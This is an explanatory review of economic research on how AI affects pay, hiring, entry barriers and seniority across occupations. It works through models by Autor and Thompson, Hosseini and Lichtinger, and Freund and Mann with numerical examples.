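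Changing tasks and changing pay could also be correlated because pay affects tasks, for example if employers give harder tasks to people they already pay more. Autor and Thompson therefore predicted changes in expertise from each occupation's tasks in 1977, when computers had only begun to change office work. They had a language model mark the routine tasks, then calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if all of those tasks disappeared. It would rise in roughly half of the occupations and fall in the rest. Over the next four decades, relative pay rose in occupations with a predicted gain in expertise and fell in those with a predicted loss. Equal gains and losses in expertise came with pay changes of about the same size.

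The equivalent result for employment depends on four occupations: telephone operators, office machine operators and two groups of factory machine operators. With these included, the predicted change in expertise has almost no relationship with employment, but without them, a predicted gain in expertise goes with a clear fall in employment. Autor and Thompson leave these occupations out because employment in them collapsed, while the model assumes that some generic work always remains for people. So the model doesn't cover occupations in which machines take over nearly all the work, which is the outcome many people fear from AI.

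### Job advertisements in 39 countries

Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) tested the same idea on generative AI in *AI, Automation, and Expertise*. They analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI could automate many of the tasks.

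Research has found that pay depended on which tasks were exposed to AI. When AI handles a human resources specialist's paperwork, she is left with difficult employee relations and judgement calls. Fewer people can do that work, so her pay rises. For roles such as junior software engineers, AI can do the specialised part of the work, so the skill that used to earn a premium is no longer scarce.

Accounts differ on what happened to pay in jobs like the software engineers'. King's College London, where Klein Teeselink works, reports that wages "decrease" when AI can perform the more specialised tasks. Klein Teeselink was more careful when he spoke to Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. He described early evidence that salaries rise in jobs where the exposed tasks need little expertise, relative to jobs with equally many exposed tasks that need a lot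 of expertise.

His claim is about the difference between the pay changes in the two jobs. If that difference were 3 percentage points, pay could have risen by 3% in the human resources job and stayed flat in the software job, stayed flat in the first and fallen by 3% in the second, or risen in both. The study therefore supports the claim that pay did worse where AI could do the expert tasks, but it is safer not to say that pay fell there.

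The consultancy PwC has built on this method to sort occupations into two groups. In "professionalised" occupations AI takes the easier tasks, and in "democratised" ones it takes the expert tasks. Tilo (2026) applied these labels to recruiters in *'Two track labour market' emerges from AI adoption, report finds*.

### Caution about the future

Some of the fall in postings may come from firms' uncertainty about AI rather than from tasks it has already taken over. King's College London reports smaller falls in countries with better digital infrastructure and larger ones in countries with stricter employment protection. Strict protection probably makes firms reluctant to hire people they may not need in a few years, because dismissing them would be hard. Klein Teeselink told Singh that his separate findings for the UK could also reflect this kind of uncertainty. If so, hiring could recover once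 firms know what AI will do for them, or fall further if it turns out to do a lot.

Results differ for firms that have adopted AI. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied such firms in 41 countries in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* They separated the productivity effect, which changes a firm's demand for all its workers, from changes in the tasks of particular types of worker. According to King's College London's *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally*, employment at the adopting firms rose because they recruited more senior people at the expense of juniors.

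The two studies can both be right. A firm that becomes more productive can grow while advertising fewer openings in its most exposed occupations. It may also take customers from firms that have not adopted AI, so that employment rises more at adopters than overall. Neither result tests the model's prediction that an occupation grows when machines take over its expert tasks. That prediction is about how many people work in the occupation, while the number of postings also depends on how often people leave.

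### How well the model fits generative AI

In the formal model, machines automate the easiest expert tasks first, then progressively harder ones. Generative AI doesn't follow that order, since it can draft a contract but can't stack a shelf. Autor and Thompson note that their approach allows tasks to be automated in any order, but the effects can then be smaller. If AI automates an occupation's hardest task, with a difficulty of 0.8, but not another with a difficulty of 0.5, the share of workers who could do the job rises from 20% to 50%. It would rise to 100% if the easier task had been automated too.

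Ranking expertise on a single scale is a bigger simplification. An electrician and a legal secretary may have trained for equally long, but neither can do the other's job. Autor and Thompson reply that their argument needs only a hierarchy in which more expert workers can do what less expert ones do. That assumption is reasonable within one line of work, but it doesn't show who would enter an occupation that becomes easier.

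Klein Teeselink expects, for example, that AI will do much of the translating and that many translators will move to tasks such as checking whether an advertisement would offend Hungarians. Someone who grew up in Hungary might do this well without ever having worked as a translator, while a trained translator of Spanish would not, even though she ranks higher on a scale of translation expertise. A single expertise score can't show that the job would become easier to enter for some people but not for others.

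The model also assumes that once a machine can do a task, nobody needs the expertise for it. But a task can count as exposed to AI and still require expertise. If AI writes a program in half the time but someone still has to find the mistakes, employers need people who understand code, perhaps more than before. Klein Teeselink told Singh that he no longer writes code himself but still checks what AI writes, and that he may no longer need a research assistant to write it for him. An assistant who would have been learning that expertise may therefore lose the work, even though the expertise is still needed.

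The distinction between expert and supporting tasks may explain why US employers asked for more experience in junior software jobs after ChatGPT's release, as Westby, Modestino and Cheng found. If AI had simply made these jobs easier, employers should have lowered their requirements. Writing a working function may be the hardest part of a junior developer's job, while for a senior developer it supports the harder work of designing and checking the whole system. So whether AI has taken an expert task or a supporting one depends on whether researchers treat junior and senior developers as one occupation or two.

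Pay data from job advertisements are limited because employers choose whether to state a salary, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Many advertisements give a range, and the successful candidate may negotiate. More importantly, an advertisement shows what an employer offers a new hire, but not what it pays existing staff, whose salaries may take years to adjust. In the model, when an occupation opens up, newcomers gain compared with their previous jobs and incumbents lose, but an advertisement doesn't show what either group earned before.

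Autor and Thompson measured changes over 38 years, long enough for people to retrain and for others to retire, while the job postings cover only the first few years after ChatGPT. Employers can stop advertising within weeks, but people need time to notice that an occupation has become easier to enter and to move into it. Early data could therefore show the fall in hiring well before any growth in the number of people in the occupation.

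## When AI lowers the skill needed to enter an occupation

In Autor and Thompson's model, automation removes tasks from an occupation. AI can also simplify a task, so that people still do it but need less training. More workers then qualify for the job, and those already in it lose some of their scarcity pay, the extra they earn because few others can do the work.

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) gives the example of nurse practitioners, who in the United States are nurses with a master's degree and advanced clinical training. A nurse practitioner guided by an AI system during a consultation could handle parts of diagnosis that used to require a physician. Patients would then have more clinicians to choose from, which would hold down physicians' pay.

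In an experiment by Cruces and colleagues, AI closed three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated Argentines on one business task, which is close to lowering the skill the task requires. But Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that such experiments can't show what happens to inequality, because everyone in them does the same task. If AI helps lawyers much more than cleaners, pay gaps between occupations can widen even as performance within each one becomes more equal.

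### Rating every task with and without AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger used the 19,265 O*NET tasks in 923 occupations. They had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, score the expertise each task requires from 1 to 5 and estimate how many months a typical adult would need to learn it to a professional standard. The median estimate was about a week for tasks that scored 1, one month for a 2, four months for a 3, a year for a 4 and five years for a 5. An occupation's entry bar is the average training time of its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

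They then asked the model which tasks the AI of December 2025 could do at least 80% of, and treated those 4,107 tasks (21%) as no longer part of the job. The model then scored the tasks again for a worker with a capable AI assistant. The share of tasks scoring 4 fell from 30% to 8%, and the share scoring 1 rose from 6% to 23%.

AI can raise the skill needed to enter an occupation by taking over its easier tasks, and lower it by making the remaining tasks easier to learn. Suppose a bookkeeper has three equally weighted tasks: coding invoices, which takes one month to learn; preparing the payroll, which takes four; and explaining a jump in costs, which takes twelve. The entry requirement, measured as the average training time, is 5.7 months. If AI takes over the coding, the requirement rises to 8 months because only the harder tasks are left. If AI also cuts the training time for payroll to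 one month and for explaining costs to four, the requirement falls to 2.5 months.

The ratings show the same pattern across the economy. The average bar for entry is 9.6 months without AI, 10.0 if AI only removes tasks, 6.5 if it only simplifies them, and 6.8 if it does both.

### Counting who newly qualifies

Lowering the skill needed to enter an occupation expands the pool of qualified workers only if some workers fell just short of the old requirement. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore calculate a Potential Supply Shift, the share of the whole workforce that newly qualifies for an occupation. They have no direct measure of each worker's expertise, so they assume it equals the level required to enter the worker's current occupation.

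Suppose ten workers have 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 20 and 60 months of training. If AI halves the training one occupation requires from 9 months to 4.5, the number who qualify rises from three to five, an additional 20% of the workforce. If it halves another occupation's requirement from 50 months to 25, the number who qualify stays at one, the worker with 60 months.

The average shift across real occupations is 11% of the workforce. The shift grows with an occupation's entry bar until roughly the 90th percentile, then drops steeply, for the same reason as in the second case. The bar rises in about 7% of occupations.

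Equally exposed occupations can have very different shifts. AI could automate about 30% of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers, but the shift is close to 30% of the workforce for the assistants and close to zero for the engineers. AI could automate some of the assistants' harder tasks, such as grading, but mostly the engineers' easier ones, such as record keeping. Aerospace engineering also requires so much skill that few workers are near the required level. Across all occupations, the share of automatable tasks explains only 7% of the variation in the shift.

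The second index, the Potential Productivity Gain, is the share of working time that AI could save in an occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger average the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, giving more weight to frequent and important tasks, and halve the result to match the 50% threshold in those ratings. The average across occupations is 17%. This index rises with expertise across the whole range, including at the highest levels.

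### New entrants against productivity

The two indices pull an occupation's pay in opposite directions, which Hosseini and Lichtinger call a race between productivity and scarcity. To a first approximation, the proportional change in pay is

$$\Delta \ln w \approx \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma+\varepsilon}\,G \;-\; \frac{1}{\sigma+\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{s\,S}{L}.$$

Here $G$ is the Potential Productivity Gain, $S$ is the Potential Supply Shift, and $L$ is the share of the workforce already in the occupation. The take-up rate $s$ is the share of newly qualified people who would choose the job at its current pay. The parameter $\sigma$ measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price, as $e$ did for the bookkeepers, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly workers respond to higher pay.

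The formula comes from solving two relationships together. Higher productivity raises what employers will pay by $\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}G$, and each 1% of extra workers lowers it by $\frac{1}{\sigma}$%. The number of workers grows by $sS/L$ because more people qualify, and changes by a further $\varepsilon$% for each 1% change in pay.

Take two invented occupations, vaccine designers and claims analysts, with $\sigma$ at 5, the value Hosseini and Lichtinger use, and $\varepsilon$ at 1:

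| | Vaccine designers | Claims analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the workforce already in the job ($L$) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Working time AI saves ($G$) | 15% | 15% |
| Share of the workforce that newly qualifies ($S$) | 3% | 21% |
| Take-up among them ($s$) | 2% | 2% |
| New entrants relative to existing workers ($sS/L$) | 12% | 84% |
| Effect of productivity on pay | +10% | +10% |
| Effect of new entrants on pay | −2% | −14% |
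| Net change in pay | +8% | −4% |

AI saves the same amount of time in both occupations, and both grow, one by about 20% and the other by about 80%. But the analysts' pay falls because so many people were just short of qualifying. The formula is only approximate for changes this large, so Hosseini and Lichtinger use it for intuition and solve the full model numerically.

### Who gains along the pay scale

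In the full model, a worker can choose any occupation whose skill requirement she meets, and pay adjusts in all occupations at once. Hosseini and Lichtinger fit the model to current US pay, then simulate the two effects separately and together.

The best-paid occupations gain most because they save the most time and few workers outside them are close to having the skill needed to enter. Upper-middle-paid occupations also save a lot of time, but as newcomers arrive they lose the extra pay that came from a shortage of qualified workers. Low-paid occupations save little time but gain indirectly, because some of their workers leave for better jobs and employers have to pay more to replace them.

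| | Variance of log pay | Pay at the 90th percentile as a multiple of the 10th |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.201 | 3.2 |
| Lower entry bars only | 0.187 | 2.9 |
| Higher productivity only | 0.253 | 3.9 |
| Both | 0.230 | 3.5 |

Lower skill requirements offset less than half of the inequality that productivity creates, so inequality between occupations, measured by the variance, still rises by about 15%. In the model, everyone in an occupation earns the same wage, so these figures cover only differences in average pay between occupations.

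Inequality still rises on net under several changes to the model. An entry bar based on an average across tasks lets strength in one task make up for weakness in another, whereas in Autor and Thompson's model the hardest remaining task decides who can enter. When Hosseini and Lichtinger gave the hardest tasks progressively more weight, the equalising effect of lower bars shrank from 6.6% to 4.0%, and the net rise in inequality grew from 15% to 21%. Measuring workers' expertise by their education instead, and allowing for people's preferences for certain jobs, gave net rises of between 3% and 15%.

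None of these checks on workers' expertise and preferences changes $\sigma$, which may matter more. For a simplified version of the model, Hosseini and Lichtinger show that pay rises more steeply with expertise exactly when $(\sigma-1)$ times the slope of the productivity gain exceeds the slope of the growth in qualified workers. They estimate the two slopes at 0.036 and 0.133. With $\sigma$ at 5, the productivity term is 0.143 before rounding, so the condition narrowly holds. With $\sigma$ at 4, the value Autor and Thompson use in their illustrations, the term is about 0.11 and the condition fails. A steeper rise in pay doesn't necessarily mean more inequality, which also depends on how many people work in each occupation, but even the change in steepness is too close to settle with one assumed value of $\sigma$.

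The entry bars reflect AI's abilities in December 2025, but the time savings come from ratings made in 2023. Newer AI probably saves more time than those ratings imply, which would shift the balance from entry towards productivity and favour the best-paid occupations.

The model also leaves out the displacement effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain that its size depends on things nobody measures well, such as the full cost of using AI in each occupation. When they added it on its own in an appendix, three plausible sets of assumptions gave variances of 0.126, 0.174 and 0.214, compared with 0.201 before AI. So the model shows how productivity and entry interact, but not whether AI as a whole will widen pay gaps. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) finds that AI narrows them, mainly through simplification.

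### How long people take to move

The model described so far ranks all workers on a single scale of expertise, as Autor and Thompson's does, and leaves out the time it takes to change occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger built a second model to deal with both problems.

This time the researchers asked a smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, how long a worker in one occupation would need to retrain for another, with and without AI. They averaged the answers into 94 broad occupational groups, which make 8,742 possible moves. Retraining time depends on the direction of the move. For example, a physician could become a nursing assistant much faster than a nursing assistant could become a physician. By these estimates, AI cuts the average retraining time by 23%, from 1.15 years to 0.89. The researchers then set the costs of leaving and entering each group so that their economic model matched how often Americans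 actually change occupation.

In this model, AI only shortens retraining. The variance of log pay between occupations falls by about 9% in the long run, from 0.208 to 0.190. Half of the fall comes within five years and 80% within nine, and the rest takes until about year 25. AI's effects on productivity could outweigh this gain much sooner, since an employer can buy an AI tool in a week. The timetable assumes that AI arrives in one step and then stops improving.

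The moves behind the 9% are large:

| Occupational group | Long-run change in workers | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | +1.1 million | −17% |
| Mathematical scientists | +0.6 million | −19% |
| Computer occupations | +1.9 million | −7% |
| Shop sales staff | −1.6 million | +5% |
| People who move materials by hand or machine | −1.8 million | +5% |

Financial clerks, a group that includes bookkeepers, also lose workers in the model, and pay rises by about 1.5% for those who stay. The model does not account for employers needing fewer bookkeepers, because it holds demand for every occupation fixed.

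### Can a language model judge how hard a job would be with AI?

Almost everything above rests on ratings by language models. The scores for work without AI look sound. Llama 3.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave occupations nearly the same scores as GPT-5.2. The models may share mistakes because they learned from much the same text, but the scores also explain 61% of the variation in the schooling employers require and 52% in average pay.

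The scores for work with AI are much harder to check, since nobody has observed large numbers of less trained people attempting these jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared the scores with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Users more often handed over the whole task and less often asked for explanations when the task was rated automatable, and the reverse was true for tasks rated easier to learn with AI. That is reasonable evidence that the ratings separate two kinds of task. But a user who asks Claude to explain a contract clause may already be a lawyer, so the question doesn't show that someone without a law degree could now do the job. Hosseini and Lichtinger call these correlations only suggestive.

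The pattern of the ratings is another reason for caution. In every category above the lowest, more than half of the tasks dropped by exactly one point once the worker had an assistant. A rater who had no idea of the effect and simply took a point off most tasks would produce much the same result. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for the scores with and without AI in the same answer.

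The retraining times have weaker support. They correlate at 0.49 with the gaps in skills and knowledge that O*NET records between occupations. That check also covers only retraining without AI, while the 9% depends on the difference AI makes.

De Souza's *AI in the Office and the Factory* (2025, revised July 2026) provides some evidence from actual workplaces. It used Brazil's official software register to study AI of all kinds, comparing effects where AI was cheaper or more expensive to develop. In production jobs, AI raised the employment of young and low-skilled workers by helping them make decisions that used to take expertise. In offices, it reduced employment, especially among young people who processed data. The production result is what we would expect when AI lowers the skill a job requires, but the office result shows that AI can also make other occupations harder to enter.

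### Licences

AI can shorten the time it takes to learn a job, but it can't shorten a degree that the law requires. About a quarter of US workers, and more than 70% of healthcare practitioners, are in occupations that need a government licence, according to *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market* (Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues, 2022). *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, estimates that a licence requirement makes workers 24% less likely to enter an occupation. The effect comes from fees and from minimum ages and levels of education, which better AI doesn't change.

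A licensing requirement can therefore determine whether pay rises or falls. If the claims analysts needed a licence, and AI didn't help anyone get it, the second term of the pay equation would be zero, and their pay would rise by about 10% instead of falling by 4%.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's second model allows some occupations, such as licensed professions, to be harder to enter, but it multiplies that difficulty by the retraining time instead of treating it separately. When AI cuts the retraining time by a quarter, the barrier created by a licence also falls by a quarter. This probably exaggerates the movement into law, where the number of workers more than doubles in the model.

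Some US states require a physician to oversee nurse practitioners' work, and others have dropped the rule. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that where nurse practitioners have more independence, they earn more and physicians earn less. Tighter rules also raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%. If AI simplifies physicians' work, it should affect them in the same way as loosening these rules.

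Dillender and colleagues studied states that stopped requiring physician oversight of nurse practitioners between 2013 and 2019 and found no change in the pay of other healthcare workers. Job advertisements for nurse practitioners rose by about 30%, starting two years after the change, and their pay rose too. The number of nurse practitioners did not grow, and they mainly responded by working slightly more hours. A nurse needs at least a master's degree to become a nurse practitioner, so employers competed for the same people. *Nurse Practitioner Oversight Ratios and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025) found that supply also hardly changed after a smaller reform, when New York, Nevada and Pennsylvania stopped limiting how many nurse practitioners one physician could supervise.

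The same limit could apply to AI that helps nurse practitioners with diagnosis. They would be able to do more of a physician's work, but their number would not grow until more nurses finished the degree. Until then, most of the gain would go to those who already hold the licence.

Whether states should loosen these rules depends on how well patients fare, and the evidence is mixed. Most of the studies Dillender and colleagues reviewed found that letting nurse practitioners work independently left patients' health unchanged or improved it. One study of emergency departments for US veterans found that nurse practitioners used more resources than physicians and got worse results. Ahn (2025), in *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*, found that once nurse practitioners could work independently, patients with several chronic conditions visited them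 more than physicians. So the patients who switch include hard cases, and a legislature that relied on AI to make up for shorter training would need to know how well AI works for those patients.

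## Winners and losers within the same occupation

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's main model, everyone in an occupation earns the same, so AI can't help one bookkeeper and hurt another. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, instead give each worker a separate skill for each kind of task. Of two people with the same job and the same pay, one can then gain from AI while the other loses.

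Job transformation is a shift in the mix of tasks within a job. Weaving is a historical example. A handloom weaver prepared the threads, threw the shuttle and beat the cloth by hand. Once power looms did most of that, weavers spent their time watching the machines, mending broken threads and replacing bobbins.

### Two lawyers

As in Autor and Thompson's model, a worker does all the tasks in her occupation that machines don't. Each takes a fixed share of her time. Apart from random variation from year to year, the logarithm of worker $i$'s pay in occupation $o$ is

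$$w_{i,o} = \mu_o + \sum_{\tau} A_{o,\tau}\, s_{i,\tau}.$$

Here $s_{i,\tau}$ is her skill at task $\tau$, $A_{o,\tau}$ is the share of her time it takes, and $\mu_o$ is a term that everyone in the occupation shares. When AI takes over one task, $\tau^*$, her time moves to the others in proportion to their old shares. Her pay changes by

$$\Delta w_{i,o} = \Delta\mu_o + A_{o,\tau^*}\Big(\sum_{\tau\neq\tau^*} A'_{o,\tau}\, s_{i,\tau} - s_{i,\tau^*}\Big),$$

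where $A'$ stands for the new shares. The first term contains the displacement and productivity effects. The bracket is her average skill at what remains, minus her skill at what AI took.

Take two invented lawyers who both earn $100 an hour. A score 0.1 higher means about 10% more output per hour on that task.

| | Time before AI | Time after AI | Document lawyer's skill | Client lawyer's skill |
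|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing documents | 40% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Dealing with clients | 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Negotiating contracts | 20% | 33% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weighted average before AI | | | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Weighted average after AI | | | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If the shared term doesn't change, the document lawyer's hourly pay falls to $79 and the client lawyer's rises to $117. If the shared term falls by 0.05, they earn $75 and $112 an hour. If AI takes over only half of the document work and the shared term doesn't change, they earn $91 and $106 an hour.

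Within an occupation, the effect of generative AI on a particular lawyer depends only on whether she is better at document work than at the rest of her job. Autor and Thompson would instead ask whether document work is the expert part of a lawyer's job.

### Inferring skills from pay and job choices

No survey records scores like these, so Freund and Mann infer them from people's pay and occupations. Their data cover 6,033 people up to 2018 and come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which has followed one cohort of Americans since that year.

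In Freund and Mann's example, economists and software engineers both write code, but economists also write prose. Suppose coding is all of an engineer's work and half of an economist's. If the pay of someone who has done both jobs implies a coding score of 0.8 as an engineer and an average of 0.6 across the two skills as an economist, her writing score must be 0.4. Someone who has only been an economist reveals less, but her choice suggests she wasn't good enough at coding to prefer engineering. Freund and Mann apply this reasoning to all occupations at once by searching for the distribution of skills that makes the observed pay and job choices most likely.

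GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, listed the skills behind each of 18,796 O*NET tasks, and a clustering algorithm then grouped tasks that need similar skills into 38 categories. Examples are "Providing Customer Service" and "Processing and Analyzing Records", which includes computing payment schedules. Another OpenAI model estimated how workers in each of 93 occupational groups divide their time among the categories.

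With 38 skills, there are 703 correlations to estimate, which is a lot for a sample of 6,033 people. When Freund and Mann generated artificial data from their model, the method recovered the values they had put in, which shows that it works if the model is right.

The time-share estimates are weaker. Freund and Mann also had the language model estimate time use in German occupations and compared its estimates with a 2012 survey of German workers. The average correlation was 0.54. It was lowest for customer service clerks, general office clerks and clerks who record figures and materials, which are similar to the occupations where the results matter most. Part of the mismatch may come from a survey item on "programming", which some respondents probably read as using a computer.

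### Who leaves, who stays and who arrives

In the 2025 version, AI takes over all of "Processing and Analyzing Records", the category with the highest average exposure in Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Bookkeepers and other financial clerks spend more of their time on it than almost any other workers.

The losers are mostly office workers who chose their jobs because they excelled at processing records. Their jobs no longer reward that skill, so they leave, usually for lower-paying jobs. The colleagues who stay tend to gain. They are no more specialised in records than the general population, and they now spend more time on customers and coordination, which they do well.

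Newcomers who were already good with customers, but whom the record-keeping had kept out of the occupation, gain most. Freund sees something similar among his doctoral students, some of whom are frustrated by how much mathematics economics requires. He told McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, that the subject would attract more people who are good at coming up with ideas if the tedious parts mattered less.

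Dauth and colleagues (2021), cited by Freund and Mann, found a similar split when German firms installed industrial robots. Workers who stayed with their firms tended to earn more, while those who left tended to lose.

Freund and Mann acknowledge, though, that the model may overstate the newcomers' gains because it lets people change occupation freely. In the model, only 18% stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the survey.

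### Why average pay can rise while incumbents lose

In the same projection, average pay rises most in the most exposed occupations, yet the people who worked there before AI lose on average. Freund and Mann explain this by splitting the change in an occupation's average pay into four parts:

| Part | What it measures | In the most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and displacement | The change that everyone in the occupation shares | Negative |
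| Task shift | Whether a typical person in the whole workforce is better at the remaining tasks than at the automated one | Positive |
| Selection | How people who chose this occupation differ from that typical person | Mixed |
| Re-sorting | The change in who works there | Positive, and the main reason average pay rises |

The first three parts describe what would happen to incumbents if nobody moved into or out of the occupation. Re-sorting is the difference between the people who end up in the occupation and those who started there.

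Suppose the document lawyer, who could stay for $79 an hour, leaves for a compliance job at $80. A qualified lawyer has been working as a mediator for $85. She has the same skills as the client lawyer, except that her document score is −0.5, so a law firm would previously have paid her only $70. It now pays $117, so she takes the job.

Average pay among lawyers rose from $100 to $117, but the two original lawyers now average about $99. The average would have been $98 if both had stayed and nobody had joined them. So re-sorting raised the average by $19, and everything else lowered it by $2.

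Workers re-sort more when they differ more in the skill that AI replaces. Freund and Mann estimate that people differ much more in how well they process records or edit text than in how well they do the manual tasks that industrial robots took over. If they are right, an occupation's average pay is a worse guide to what happens to its workers now than it was when factories bought robots. McKay suggests that people differ more in information skills because these generally take years of education or experience to acquire.

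### What changed when prices could move

The 2025 projection assumes that customers would buy any amount of an occupation's work at the same price. In the April 2026 version, Freund and Mann (2026) let prices adjust and find that moderate exposure helps workers on average and high exposure harms them, with large differences within occupations. The return to social skills rises, the return to analytical skills falls, and low earners gain more than high earners.

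In Freund and Mann's slides of June 2026, an occupation that produces more now has to accept a lower price, and they assume that a 1% fall in its relative price makes customers buy 2% more. AI also now takes over part of every category instead of all of one, in line with the share of that category's O*NET tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' ratings mark as fully automatable. In the 2025 results, incumbents lost more the more exposed their occupation was, whereas in the 2026 results pay first rises with exposure and then falls. Since both the pricing and the scenario changed, prices alone may not explain the difference.

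This pattern comes from how people choose jobs. Someone who loses a little paperwork probably took the job for its other tasks, and she gets more time for what she does best. Someone whose job is mostly record-keeping probably took it because she was good at that work. When Freund and Mann kept each occupation's mix of tasks fixed, the initial rise disappeared.

The 2026 results now place both the biggest gains and the biggest losses among workers who stay in highly exposed occupations, although one backup slide still puts the biggest losses among those who leave. Freund and Mann call the stayers who lose "trapped" because the other jobs they would likely take depend on the same skills, so pay falls there too. Fan (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a separate model. In that study, automation and AI are concentrated in occupations that use similar skills, so few workers move and pay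 gaps widen.

The return to a skill is the extra pay that goes with having one standard deviation more of it. AI raises the return to social skills and to hands-on work that doesn't follow a routine, such as the skilled trades. Analytical skills are more common among high earners, so a fall in the return to these skills lowers pay more at the top of the scale. The differences are small, since the average change in pay is at most about 3% at any point on the scale.

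Hosseini and Lichtinger, by contrast, found that AI widens pay gaps between occupations, mainly because the best-paid ones save the most time. Freund and Mann leave out most of that effect because they assume AI is only just good enough to be worth using. Their result for low earners therefore reflects changes in the mix of tasks. Much cheaper or better AI could add gains for top earners that outweigh the effect on low earners.

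The model's fit to past data is also mixed. It reproduces the rise in the return to social skills after 2000. Across occupations, its predictions correlate with the data at 0.94 for the number of workers but only 0.49 for average pay, which is a weakness in a model meant to predict pay.

### An older cohort, fixed skills and fixed jobs

The people in the 1979 survey are now in their sixties. For the 2025 version, Freund and Mann repeated the estimation with a similar survey of about 8,000 Americans that began in 1997. They got nearly the same distribution of skills, so the cohort's age probably matters little. But the estimates can't show whether AI has already changed how much people differ, for instance by helping weak writers more than strong ones.

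Skills also stay fixed in the model, whereas in other models they grow with work. The document lawyer doesn't get better with clients however many she meets. Freund and Mann therefore say the 2025 results apply to roughly the first three to five years. Freund also suggested to McKay that people who chose jobs with a lot of learning may be good at learning, and so may find it easier to move.

As a check, Freund and Mann assumed that workers are more productive if they were in the same occupation the year before. The share who stay in their occupation each year rose to 67%, close to the real figure, and the results were very similar. But reaching that share required a productivity bonus of about 65% after one year. Learning alone can hardly explain a bonus that large, so the bonus probably also stands in for licences, lost seniority and other barriers to changing occupation.

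The last assumption is that each occupation keeps the same bundle of tasks. If each occupation consisted of a single task, everyone who stayed in it would see the same change in pay. But employers can redraw jobs, and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models how they decide. Splitting work between two people takes extra time because one has to hand it over to the other. An employer can avoid the handover by giving all the work to one person, but must then pay for both skills even though the worker uses only one at a time. If handing work over took no time, every task would become a separate job.

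AI could lead employers to make jobs narrower or broader. If it makes work easier to hand over, jobs become narrower. If it lowers the skill each task requires, less skill goes unused and employers combine more tasks in one job.

After AI takes over the documents, two thirds of the document lawyer's job is client work, which she does badly, and she earns $79 an hour. If the firm split the job and had her only negotiate contracts, her average score would be 0.6 instead of 0.4, and she would earn $96 an hour.

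## Jobs for entry-level and experienced workers since 2022

Since 2022, employment of young Americans has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI, while the number of older workers in those occupations has grown. One might have expected employers to hire more beginners, because in many of the early experiments novices gained more from AI than experienced workers did.

### Why employers may want fewer novices, even faster ones

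Experiments measure how much novices can do in an hour, but not how many hours of novice work employers will buy. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger 2025, revised May 2026) models a firm where juniors do the simpler tasks and seniors the harder ones. In the model, AI takes over some of the simplest tasks, which reduces juniors' hours. It also speeds up the remaining tasks, more for juniors than for seniors, so the firm needs fewer hours for the same work. Juniors gain only if AI lets them take on tasks that seniors used to do.

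Suppose a firm employs a junior and an experienced bookkeeper, who each work 40 hours a week. The junior spends 15 hours coding invoices and 25 on payroll and letters. AI takes over the coding and cuts payroll and letters to 15 hours. The experienced bookkeeper's work, such as looking into discrepancies, falls from 40 hours to 36. AI speeds up the junior far more, but the firm now needs only 15 hours of her time to serve the same clients. She keeps a full-time job only if the firm wins many more clients or she takes over 25 hours of her colleague's work.

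To check the model, Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model match a sample of job advertisements to O*NET tasks. After 2023, firms that had adopted generative AI listed exposed tasks less often in ads for junior jobs, but not in ads for senior jobs. Tasks typical of senior jobs did not noticeably move into junior ads, so juniors don't seem to be getting the harder work that could make up for their losses.

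Junior workers' knowledge may also be easier for AI to copy. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, while experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which AI may make more valuable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by scoring each occupation on both kinds of knowledge. The codified score rises with the schooling a job requires and its use of subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score rises with the experience and on-the-job training a job requires, and with activities such as coaching people and resolving conflicts. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and employment of older workers grew faster in those with high tacit scores.

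The result for tacit knowledge holds among occupations with similar shares of graduates, but the result for codified knowledge does not, which is unsurprising because the codified score depends heavily on schooling. The theory also doesn't fit well with the customer support experiment, in which the assistant seemed to pass on the tacit habits of the best agents.

### What American payrolls show

ADP runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed firms that used ADP for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by beta score and compared age groups. About 30% of the records have no job title, so they filled gaps from the same worker's other records where they could.

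They see no widespread loss of jobs to AI because total employment kept growing, even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to it. But people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even large changes among them hardly affect the total.

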